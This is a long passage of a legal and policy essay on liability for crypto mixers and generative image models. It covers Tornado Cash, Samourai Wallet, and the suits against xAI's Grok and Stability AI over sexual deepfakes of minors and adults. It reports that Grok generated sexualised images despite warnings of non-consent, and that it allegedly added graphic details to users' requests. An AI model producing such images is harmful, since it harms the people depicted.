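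*Van Loon* does not defeat the sanctions charge. The Treasury had separately sanctioned the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers who used the pools, so prosecutors can accuse Storm of helping a sanctioned group without showing that the software was property.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard arguments in April 2026 on whether to acquit Roman Storm despite the verdict. In late August she had still not decided, and she moved the retrial on the two deadlocked charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm faces up to five years in prison on the charge he was found guilty of, DeFi Education Fund notes.

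### Samourai Wallet's founders

Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a phone app for holding bitcoin with a built-in mixing service called Whirlpool. Users kept their own keys, so the founders could not spend users' coins, but they did operate the central server that grouped payments for mixing. Whirlpool stopped when the American authorities and their foreign partners seized Samourai's servers in April 2024, whereas Tornado Cash's pools kept running through sanctions, arrests and a trial.

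Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had the kind of evidence that led to StreamCast being held liable. In a private message, Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". On Dread, a forum for users of illegal online markets, Hill had recommended Whirlpool to someone who wanted to clean dirty bitcoin. The founders' investor materials listed participants in dark and grey markets among the expected customers.

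Both men pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that transmitted money they knew came from crime. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years and Hill to four. Their messages to criminals made the case look very bad, but the offence they admitted, as with Storm, required proof only of knowledge, not that they had courted anyone.

### What giving up control achieved

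| | NanoCore | Tornado Cash | Samourai Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control kept | Could disable licensed copies, but not pirated ones | None over the pools; some over the website and later tools | Ran the mixing server; never held users' coins |
| Knowledge of crime | Saw customers discuss hacking | Pertsev followed chats about stolen Ether | Founders wrote about laundering themselves |
| Promotion | Sold on a forum known for hacking | Offered to everyone as a privacy tool | Recommended to people with criminal money |
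| Revenue | $25 a copy, plus fees from Net Seal | Relayer fees for some token holders; none from the pools | Fees from mixing |

Knowledge is the only thing prosecutors could show against every author. Control does not separate the guilty from the innocent, since Huddleston had the most power over his customers and used it against some of them, but still went to prison. Promotion is a better guide. A court applying the inducement rule to these facts would probably hold Huddleston and the Samourai founders liable. It would find Tornado Cash much harder, because the public case against its developers concerns what they knew and kept building rather than whom they invited to use it.

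The ceremony kept the software running, defeated the sanctions and left the authorities with no server to seize. It protected the developers far less, because they could be identified and found, and they kept working on the project. They maintained a website and built the relayer system after the pools could no longer be altered, and each of those acts was a new choice that a prosecutor could put before a judge.

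Hiding who runs a service is a separate kind of protection, and it can also fail. Roman Sterlingov denied running Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

Published model weights are as hard to recall as Tornado Cash's immutable pools, but a pool mixes money automatically when a user sends some. The Dutch judges said that the Tornado Cash software itself carries out the crime. That would be harder to say of a model file, which does nothing until someone runs it.

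### Code, privacy and American policy

People can have lawful reasons for wanting privacy, which is hard to get on a public ledger. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. The rest was not necessarily clean, since mixers exist to prevent such tracing, but the estimated share is lower than the share of infringing files on Grokster's network. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer who won political asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, told the Dutch conference that such tools let activists keep working as financial rules tighten.

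The argument that code is speech has helped these defendants less. The users in *Van Loon* raised a First Amendment claim, lost on it in the trial court and did not appeal that ruling. The Treasury had also told them that they could still interact with Tornado Cash's open-source code but could not move money through it. For most software, that is a sensible way to distinguish publishing a program from running a business with it. Huddleston and the Samourai founders were plainly running businesses. The distinction is much less clear for an immutable contract, because putting the code on the blockchain also launches the service.

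The Justice Department has moved towards the developers' position. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and similar services for what their users do. That August, about two weeks after Storm's verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then running the department's Criminal Division, said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the department would not approve new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on if the software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and gives no third party custody and control of their assets.

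That second promise goes further than the first. Galeotti's remark about ill intent concerns what the author wanted, which is roughly the test in *Grokster*. His exemption for decentralised software depends only on who controls the money, so for that one offence it would protect even an author who gave up control in order to profit from launderers. Prosecutors could still bring charges of laundering and sanctions evasion, which have their own requirements of knowledge or purpose, and they have since asked to retry Storm on both.

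Developers want a statute because a later attorney general could withdraw either promise. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, and members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect code developers from prosecution, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). If Congress protects everyone who lacks control over users' money, developers will have a strong reason to hold more ceremonies like the one in 2020. A law that protected developers unless they set out to serve criminals would give them less reason to do so, but prosecutors would again have to search chat logs for evidence of intent.

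## Grok sold through other companies' apps

Three teenagers allege that Elon Musk's company xAI tried to escape responsibility by selling access to its image generator through other companies' apps. They sued in a federal court in California on 16 March 2026, in *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, part of Musk's company SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok and Grok Imagine, a tool that generates and edits pictures and videos. It kept its image generator on its own servers, whereas Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change their software.

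### The alleged "cut-out"

The three plaintiffs come from Tennessee, and two were still minors when they sued. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that a person one of the girls trusted used AI to turn ordinary photographs of all three into sexual images, and that he traded images of her with strangers online. He allegedly had such images of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him in December 2025. The plaintiffs describe lasting anxiety and a fear that the images will keep resurfacing.

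Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, who cite the police, he used an unnamed app that relied on xAI's technology. He did not use Grok or Musk's social network, X. The plaintiffs call the app a "cut-out" and allege that selling through companies like the app's maker, often abroad, let xAI "attempt to outsource the liability".

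Only part of this is on the public record. On 28 January 2026 xAI announced a programming interface for Grok Imagine, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive pictures. It named HeyGen, Fal, ComfyUI, Invideo and Flora as customers. The complaint does not identify any of them as the maker of the app. The images date from July to December 2025, so the January announcement cannot show how the app got access to Grok.

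The plaintiffs plead most of the rest "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they have reason to believe but cannot yet prove. They believe xAI licensed its image models to middlemen, that this app was a licensee or had bought access some other way, and that xAI's servers generated the pictures. They also believe xAI used the app to shield itself from liability.

That last allegation has the least support. AI companies routinely sell access to their models through programming interfaces, just as gun makers sell through wholesalers, so the practice is weak evidence of a company's motive. If the app bought its access from a reseller, xAI may never have known about the app. A memo recommending foreign apps because they would take the blame would strengthen the allegation, but the plaintiffs can demand such documents only if their case reaches discovery.

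The case now depends less on Grok being sold through other companies' apps. In July 2026 the plaintiffs added two others whose abusers allegedly used Grok's own app, as Lieff Cabraser announced. They also added a second defendant, Stability AI, over its open-weight image models.

### What xAI could still control

Selling access through an app spreads responsibility much less than publishing the weights would. The plaintiffs allege that every picture made through a licensed app comes from xAI's servers, and they argue that a company that lets its model leave its servers risks having it copied. If they are right, xAI kept the usual controls over a hosted model and could also have cut off an app whose customers kept asking for abuse images. It may not have known who those customers were, but it could have required the app to collect that information as a condition of access.

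xAI used some of this control in January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures on X. It first limited some of Grok's image features there to paying subscribers, then restricted the editing of pictures. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, notes that Grok was still making sexualised images in early February, even when Reuters' testers warned it that the people shown had not consented. The restrictions worked badly, but xAI could at least keep changing them.

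The plaintiffs' main legal argument is also based on these same servers. They claim that xAI itself produced, possessed and distributed the images, because all three happened on its equipment. Keeping the model on its own servers protects it from being copied, but may also have connected xAI more closely to the images.

### The evidence of promotion, safeguards and revenue

The plaintiffs do not bring an inducement claim, but many of their allegations match the kinds of evidence that persuaded Justice Souter in *Grokster*. The most important evidence in that case was that the companies had tried to attract Napster's users.

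The nearest equivalent is xAI's promotion of "spicy" content. In July 2025 an employee announced that Grok Imagine had a spicy mode "that can do nudity". Musk posted a video of a nearly nude woman that August, and in November Grok's account on X explained how to get adult content. But sexual pictures of imaginary adults are generally lawful, and many people want them, so this marketing is more like that of the pistols with Spanish names than like StreamCast's campaign. The plaintiffs cite no message inviting anyone to make images of children. The man in Tennessee used another company's app, and the complaint does not describe how that app was advertised.

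The plaintiffs allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards. They count a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) among these, yet they acknowledge that Grok purportedly had one forbidding sexual material involving children. Other instructions, which xAI published in November 2025, help the plaintiffs more. They directed Grok 4 to assume good intent and not to read "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning underage. Whoever wrote them had evidently considered ambiguous requests and decided to give users the benefit of the doubt. It is unclear whether these instructions applied to pictures requested through an outside app.

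The plaintiffs also argue that an image model able to make sexual pictures of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children. On that view, the only adequate safeguard is to refuse all sexual pictures, so offering a spicy mode was itself the failure. This seems too strong, because the plaintiffs also describe filters that check a finished picture and can withhold it, and even an imperfect filter could stop many abuse images. Even if they are right, missing safeguards cannot establish inducement under *Grokster* without other evidence of intent.

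After the January restrictions, xAI charged $30 or $40 a month for the subscriptions that unlocked Grok's image features on X. The plaintiffs say the paywall merely ensured that xAI would profit from abuse. It might also have made abusers easier to identify, since paying users usually give their names. In August 2025, Musk had defended spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax, apparently because pornography was easier to find on VHS. The comparison suggests he expected sexual content to attract customers, but lawful content could have done so too.

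Together, these allegations suggest that xAI wanted people to make sexual pictures and knew, or should have known, that some would be of children, but they don't show that it wanted pictures of children. There is somewhat stronger evidence that it wanted people to use Grok to undress adults without their consent. On 31 December 2025, while X users were asking Grok to put women in bikinis, Musk asked it for a picture of himself in one. He called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026; "CSAM" means child sexual abuse material). Musk had consented to his own picture, but his post drew attention to a feature that people were using on women who had not.

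The Tennessee images existed before Musk's post. The post therefore matters more to later victims' claims, as does the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the following days.

### Who made the picture?

In an inducement claim, the direct actor is someone other than the supplier. In their first three claims, the plaintiffs instead accuse xAI itself of committing offences covered by Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child sexual abuse offences recover at least $150,000 each.

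Their argument is partly technical. A user writes a request, but the model performs every step that turns visual static into a picture, without the user's direction. The photographs were lawful when they reached xAI's servers and became unlawful only after the model altered them. On this account, the man in Tennessee was more like a customer commissioning a picture than a photographer taking one.

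*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 copyright case, supports a respectable argument against this. The federal appeals court in New York held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder made the copies, although the cable company owned and ran the machines. The man in Tennessee did more than those customers, since he chose the girls, supplied their photographs and wanted the result to be sexual.

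Even if a court decides that xAI made the images, the statute punishes only someone who produces them knowingly, and perhaps no employee saw these requests. The film studios suing MiniMax do not face this problem, because direct copyright infringement requires no knowledge. If the court treated xAI as the direct actor, the Tennessee plaintiffs would not have to prove that it wanted the abuse, but they would still have to prove what it knew.

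In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court answered the question of authorship more directly when it ruled against OpenAI in a lawsuit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine German songs in reply to simple requests. The court held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for those answers because OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for how the models were built and run. The judgment was open to appeal.

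The Munich reasoning only partly fits the Tennessee case. A user who asks for a song's lyrics contributes almost nothing to the answer, since the lyrics come from the model. But a user who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude chooses the victim and the purpose, and the model generates the body. Neither the user nor the model could have made that image alone, so a rule that assigns it to a single author will tend to excuse either the user or the model's supplier.

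Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is testing the same point in London. After she publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users generated sexualised images of her. She is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, arguing that the way xAI designed and trained Grok made the images possible. She wants a court order requiring the company to stop Grok from making manipulated pictures of her.

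In its written defence, dated 29 October 2026, the company argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also says that it removed the images that broke its rules, and that the others could not invade her privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious. That last argument would be hard to use against the Tennessee plaintiffs, who say their images looked entirely real.

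Asato replies that the company has admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. Claims Journal quotes her as saying that the company "wants to have it both ways". If she can prove the rewriting, it may matter more than who owned the servers, because a company that adds sexual details to a user's request can hardly claim that the user alone decided what the picture would show.

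### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Maruf reports for CNN that the company accuses him of opening several accounts and using Grok to turn non-sexual photographs into explicit ones without the subjects' consent. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first in which an AI company has sued a user over the output of the company's own system. The case went to Reed O'Connor, the Texas judge who ruled against the federal rule on gun kits.

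xAI relies on its terms of service, which forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children. They also contain an indemnity clause, which xAI says obliges the man to cover its costs if his victims sue it. The company says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, resulting in at least 244 arrests.

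Those numbers resemble the warnings and suspensions that helped Cox against Sony, and they are better evidence of effort than an unenforced licence. The Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers dispute their value, alleging that by early 2026 the police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the company had left out information that would identify users. For one of the new plaintiffs, xAI allegedly reported only the original, innocent photograph and then ignored investigators' requests. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that her stepfather had allegedly made more than 7,000 images of her.

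Suing the user may be fair, since he is accused of the worst conduct of anyone involved. But the indemnity clause cannot take away a victim's claim against xAI, because she never agreed to it. xAI can also collect under the clause only if the user has money. And xAI could sue him only because it ran the service, held his accounts and had a contract with him. If he had used another company's app, he might have agreed only to that company's terms, and xAI would have had to pursue that company instead.

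### Section 230 and the first rulings

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This gives American internet companies a defence that file-sharing networks could not use against copyright claims. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) wrote in March that the Tennessee case could test how far Section 230 reaches.

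The protection covers only other people's content, and the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing material as a provider of that material. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who sued xAI in January over sexual images of her, therefore argues that whatever Grok generates is "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge.

Both sides could draw on an older Ninth Circuit ruling. In 2008 the court held that the housing website Roommates.com was not protected from liability where it required users to answer questions that allegedly violated housing law, but was protected for whatever they typed in an open comments box. The test was whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. xAI could compare Grok's prompt box to the comments box. The plaintiffs could answer that Grok itself supplied what made these pictures unlawful, a realistic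 sexual image of a child. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger, especially if Grok adds details of its own.

xAI has invoked the First Amendment in its challenge to Minnesota's law on nudification apps, and this could complicate a Section 230 defence. In Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state's lawyers argue that any speech at stake belongs to Grok's users. If xAI persuaded a court that the pictures were its own speech, it would struggle to say elsewhere that other people had made them. The state's position is awkward too, because it gives xAI a reason to call the users the authors.

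Virginia and Oregon avoided much of this problem when they sued on 23 November 2026. Both accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, so the cases concern its own statements about the product as well as users' actions. The company says that users deliberately got around its protections and that it has since tightened them (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

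The published rulings have mostly concerned where people may sue. X's terms send users' lawsuits to northern Texas. When a woman sued over nude pictures, a New York judge refused in July to delay the case's transfer there, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). But a California judge refused to pause a class action over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

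xAI had argued that three of the four plaintiffs in that case clicked "Got it" on a notice of its new terms. The fourth is not alleged to have used X at all, KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* notes. Her father allegedly made the images of her. Many victims of image abuse will be in her position, with no contract for the company to enforce. None of these rulings decides whether xAI or the user made the pictures.

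### Do people blame someone less for acting through another?

xAI's alleged use of other companies as cut-outs might help it with a jury even if it made no legal difference. Several economists have used games with real money to study how people behave, and how others judge them, when an intermediary does the unpleasant part for them.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with someone else. Some made the decision themselves, while others hired an agent to make it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. People could get a selfish result by choosing an agent who would deliver it, without refusing anyone themselves.

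*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) examined how outsiders judge people who act through an intermediary. One player could keep money at a poorer player's expense, either directly or through an intermediary, and an observer with nothing at stake could then punish the first player. Observers punished less when there was an intermediary. People also got less credit for good deeds done through someone else.

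In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), one player chose between giving all four players 5 points each and giving 9 each to themselves and one other player, which left the remaining two with 1 each. The first player could also delegate the choice to the other player who would get 9. When that player chose the unfair split, the losers directed most of their punishment at the delegate rather than the first player. Players were also more willing to delegate when they could be punished.

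*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human agent with a machine. Its 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, used tasks such as reporting die rolls, where a higher number earned more money. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. In another condition, people could set a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Only 12% to 16% were honest in that condition.

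That last result measures cheating, not blame, and it does not fit the man in Tennessee well, since he presumably had to ask for what he wanted. It may apply better to a company that gives its model permissive general instructions and leaves the model to handle difficult requests.

Coffman's observers are the closest to jurors, because they had no stake in the outcome. But they were judging decisions about small sums in a laboratory, without a judge's instructions, lawyers' arguments or other jurors to persuade. The players in these games also delegated a particular decision, whereas xAI allegedly sold a general capability to an app whose customers decided how to use it. Jurors might blame xAI even less than the experiments suggest, because two parties stood between the company and the images. Its lawyers would blame the man and the app. The plaintiffs' lawyers would try to counter that by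 showing that the pictures came from xAI's own servers.

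## Stable Diffusion and the fine-tuned models built on it

Stability AI, the other company the Tennessee teenagers are suing, publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image models, giving up the control that xAI kept. Anyone with a good graphics card can run the models at home, and people have used them much as the stranger, the app company and the subscriber did in the hypothetical case of the fake nude.

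### From the dataset to the user

The chain begins with pictures that people had put on the web. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.85 billion images with their captions. LAION had gathered the links and captions automatically, and it gave the list away. LAION could have screened the list before publishing it, and anyone who trained a model on it could have screened it again.

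In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries in LAION's list of image links appeared to lead to images of child sexual abuse. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. He had used services that compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, then searched for entries resembling the matches. He probably undercounted, because fingerprint matching misses images that aren't already known and many of the links no longer worked by 2023. His count also doesn't measure how much these images affected a model trained on billions of images. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but a model that has learned about children and about adult sex can combine the two without them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the old one stayed in circulation.

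Researchers at LMU Munich and at Runway, a New York software company, designed the base model. Stability AI supplied the computing power and released the model in August 2022. The download was free, but the model's popularity was still worth money to Stability AI, which raised $101 million from investors that October.

A developer can choose the training data and decide whether to publish the model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards on Stable Diffusion's first release as a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and a filter that blocked sexual pictures. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off by editing the code. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 four months earlier but kept it on its own servers, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals.

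Early abuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces the model could already reproduce. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that reached users in September 2022, then let them train the model to reproduce a new face from three to five photographs. Most people now make a LoRA instead, a small file of adjustments that works only when loaded with the base model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making one takes as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. On Civitai, the main site for sharing such files, the makers of models tagged "Celebrity" had received only about $1,500 in tips between them.

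Civitai had more to gain. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and more than $5 million in venture funding by November 2024. It sold a virtual currency called Buzz, which users could offer as "bounties" for a model or picture they wanted. Of 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, 323 were for depictions of real people, including some sexual images that the site's rules forbade. A host can refuse a file, delete it or ban its uploader, but can do nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

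The app company charges the user and, if it runs the model on its own servers, sees the photograph, so it can do most of what xAI could. A user with some technical skill can skip the app and run the model at home, where nobody else can intervene.

People still use Stable Diffusion and the models built on it to make sexual fakes. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 of these images over 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan board where users ask strangers to make them. They traced about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and found that 56% of the targets were not celebrities. Both figures rely on automated classifiers. The classifier that identified celebrities was right 88% of the time on a test set of 100 images.

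### What Stability AI filtered, and when

Stability AI's releases over the following year are the main evidence of what it intended. The first dispute was over version 1.5. In October 2022 Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, said the company was holding back new releases because regulators and the public wanted more done to stop illegal uses. Runway published version 1.5 anyway, on 20 October. Stability AI asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, said his company and the Munich researchers had created the model and Stability AI had donated computing power.

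That dispute helps Stability AI on intent, because a company that wanted the misuse is unlikely to have tried to delay the model most useful for it. The dispute also shows that the company knew the risk. Runway deleted its own copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users' copies remained, and Hawkins and colleagues later counted over 3 million downloads a month there.

Version 2.0 followed on 24 November 2022. Stability AI had removed adult content from the training data using LAION's classifier, which scores how likely each picture is to be sexual. The Verge reported that Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, told users that an open model could not include both children and sexual content, so one had to be removed. Some users called the filter censorship, and others complained that the new version was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists.

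On 7 December the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. It said that the old filter had wrongly removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model bad at drawing them, and that the new one still removed adult content. According to the model's documentation, version 2.0 had excluded any picture that the classifier scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most of the additional training for 2.1 allowed scores up to 0.98. At that threshold, the filter removed only pictures that the classifier was almost certain were sexual.

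Even so, version 2.1 did not bring back sexual use of the model. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms and got more than 179,000 results for the version 1 models, 128 for versions 2.0 and 2.1 together, and at least 300,000 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. They infer from this usage that the company had gone back to training on sexual pictures. That is plausible, but SDXL's technical report does not discuss such content.

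Their counts of fine-tuned models cannot show that filtering version 2 prevented much abuse overall. Users had made 37,075 sexual models from version 1 and only 186 from version 2. But by the ratios that Kamachee and colleagues give, users had also made roughly 75,000 non-sexual models from version 1 and under 1,000 from version 2, so people who wanted nothing sexual had avoided version 2 as well. The sexual share fell from roughly one model in three to one in six, which suggests that the filter had some effect. Most of the drop in absolute numbers, though, came from people staying with the older models, which they could still download.

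### Counting the deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute made the best-known count of the add-on models. They used Civitai's API to list every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most of the subjects were women, including 97 of the 100 most downloaded. Some were hardly celebrities, such as an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

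These figures measure supply rather than abuse, since one download may produce thousands of pictures or none. A model of an actress can make pictures of her that aren't sexual, and only 14.5% of the listed models were tagged "sexy", with far fewer tagged "nude". But Civitai's rules forbade sexual uses, so creators had good reason not to advertise them. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models do. They also relied on creators to tag their models correctly and could not see models shared privately.

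Uploading was very concentrated. The models came from 2,804 accounts, and one account had posted 975 of them. A host could therefore have removed a large part of the catalogue by banning its few busiest uploaders.

### Hosts and payment firms

Until 2025 Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people but allowed models that imitated real people, provided the sample pictures on the model's page were not explicit. A creator could follow the rule by advertising a model with a clothed portrait, and users could then generate nude images with it on their own computers. The site was stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images.

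In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to reproduce a real person's likeness. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Civitai's card processor stopped serving it that month anyway. The technology news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to people who make non-consensual pornography. Those people soon organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face.

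Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the subject's consent. But it was slow to enforce the rule, and some of the models stayed up for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words such as "undress", "teen" and "petite" and found more than 29,000 models. Many of these may be harmless, because the search terms also included "realistic" and "girl".

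Nobody seems to have measured how much abuse the ban prevented. The Oxford data end before the ban. The 4chan fakes date from eight to ten months after it and show that people could still find or make what they needed. The ban probably stopped mainly casual users, who would have used a ready-made model but would not train one.

Payment firms can stop serving a host without knowing anything about a particular picture or proving what the host intended. They can therefore act quickly, and probably no court case has changed Civitai's rules as much as they have. But they also cut off lawful adult material and people who had nothing to do with it, and nobody can appeal a card processor's cautious decision to a judge. They have little power over a board like the one on 4chan, where strangers make the pictures for free.

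### The claims against Stability AI

The amended complaint of 14 July 2026 alleges that the app used on the three Tennessee girls' photographs "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, 2026). The plaintiffs had already linked the app to xAI. Because an app can offer several models, they may have to prove which model produced each picture.

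The plaintiffs say that Stability AI trained its early models on a dataset known to contain child abuse images, and that when a version with stronger restrictions proved unpopular, the company removed the restrictions to win users back. According to CyberScoop, the complaint describes the company as giving in to "disgruntled" users. Annika Martin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told NPR that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit. Stability AI replied that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it has robust safeguards and works with civil society groups to improve them. The court does not appear to have ruled on these claims yet.

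The alleged rollback matters to the plaintiffs' claims only if the app used SDXL or a later model. If the app ran on version 1.5, as many do, Runway had already published the model before Stability AI tightened or loosened anything, so the rollback would have made no difference to these girls. The plaintiffs would then have to rely on their separate complaint about how Stability AI trained and released the first models.

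The plaintiffs do not plead inducement, and on the public evidence they would probably lose if they did. They would need to show that Stability AI set out to promote abuse. Restoring a feature because users missed it shows that the company wanted those users, but many of them wanted lawful nudity, or just better hands and faces. There is no known advertisement like MiniMax's, nor any known emails like StreamCast's about Napster. Under *Grokster*, the looser filter could only reinforce evidence of that kind. This assessment would change entirely if an internal analysis from December 2022 emerged showing that the users the company had lost were mostly making fakes of real people, and recommending a looser filter to get them back.

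A judge has been more receptive to a copyright claim based on Stability AI's intent. In August 2024, William Orrick let a group of artists proceed with a claim that the company had induced infringement, partly because Mostaque had boasted of compressing an enormous collection of images into a small file that could recreate them. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes Orrick as saying that whether the claim was for inducement or direct infringement depended on how the model works and how other people use it. He ruled before *Cox*, which Stability AI now cites against similar claims.

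The evidence of knowledge is much better. A chief executive who says that an open model cannot safely include both children and sexual content has identified the exact danger. If his company later released a model with both, it could hardly call the result unforeseeable. That would be enough to reject a plea of ignorance under Thompson's moral standard.

It may not be enough in law. Under *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, knowing that some unidentified customers will commit crimes normally amounts to indifference, and Stability AI knew less about its users than the gun makers knew about their dealers. The plaintiffs also sue under a trafficking statute that covers people who profit from a venture they should have known involved trafficking. That mental standard is easier to meet, but they must show that Stability AI took part in a venture with a man who had downloaded an app. Their claim that the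 company itself produced the images is weaker than the same claim against xAI, because nobody has shown that the computer that made them belonged to Stability AI.

A defective design claim suits the facts best, because the plaintiffs don't have to prove what the company intended. They can argue that Stability AI had a safer design available, and their best evidence is version 2.0, which the company built, released and described as an improvement. Plaintiffs in design cases can rarely point to the same manufacturer's earlier product as the alternative.

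Stability AI has two good replies. First, the filter that made the model safer also made it worse at drawing people. Second, anyone could teach a filtered model to draw nudes again by fine-tuning it, or keep using version 1.5. Kamachee and colleagues answer the second by arguing that making misuse harder reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it. They cite a method that removes a model's ability to make sexual images and withstood 2,500 steps of retraining. Researchers published that method long after SDXL came out, so it is better evidence of what the company should do now than of what it should have done in 2023.

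### The person who made the harmful version

Stability AI can also argue that its base model is overwhelmingly a lawful tool. Hawkins and colleagues checked 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants by hand and classed 810, or 7.3%, as deepfake models. Only 3.7% had names that advertised sexual content. They left out rarely used models and judged by names and descriptions, so they may have missed some, but even if both shares were doubled, most variants would have other uses. Artists, designers and researchers use the same weights, and nobody could release a version that works only for people with lawful purposes.

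On this view the responsible person is whoever gathered 20 photographs of a woman and trained a model to reproduce her. He chose the victim, and neither the developer nor LAION had heard of her. Stability AI could add that other companies would have released similar models if it had not. Black Forest Labs released its Flux models in August 2024, and by that December 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were deepfakes. Cui and colleagues traced two-thirds of the videos on 4chan to Wan, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

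The companies in the chain use the same kind of argument when they are sued. EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over pictures in the LAION data. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the defence motions filed in October. Stability AI says users make the outputs. Runway and DeviantArt say they did not train the model, and DeviantArt adds that it only used one that somebody else had trained. Each of these statements may be true, but together they would leave EVOX to sue a large number of anonymous users. A hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

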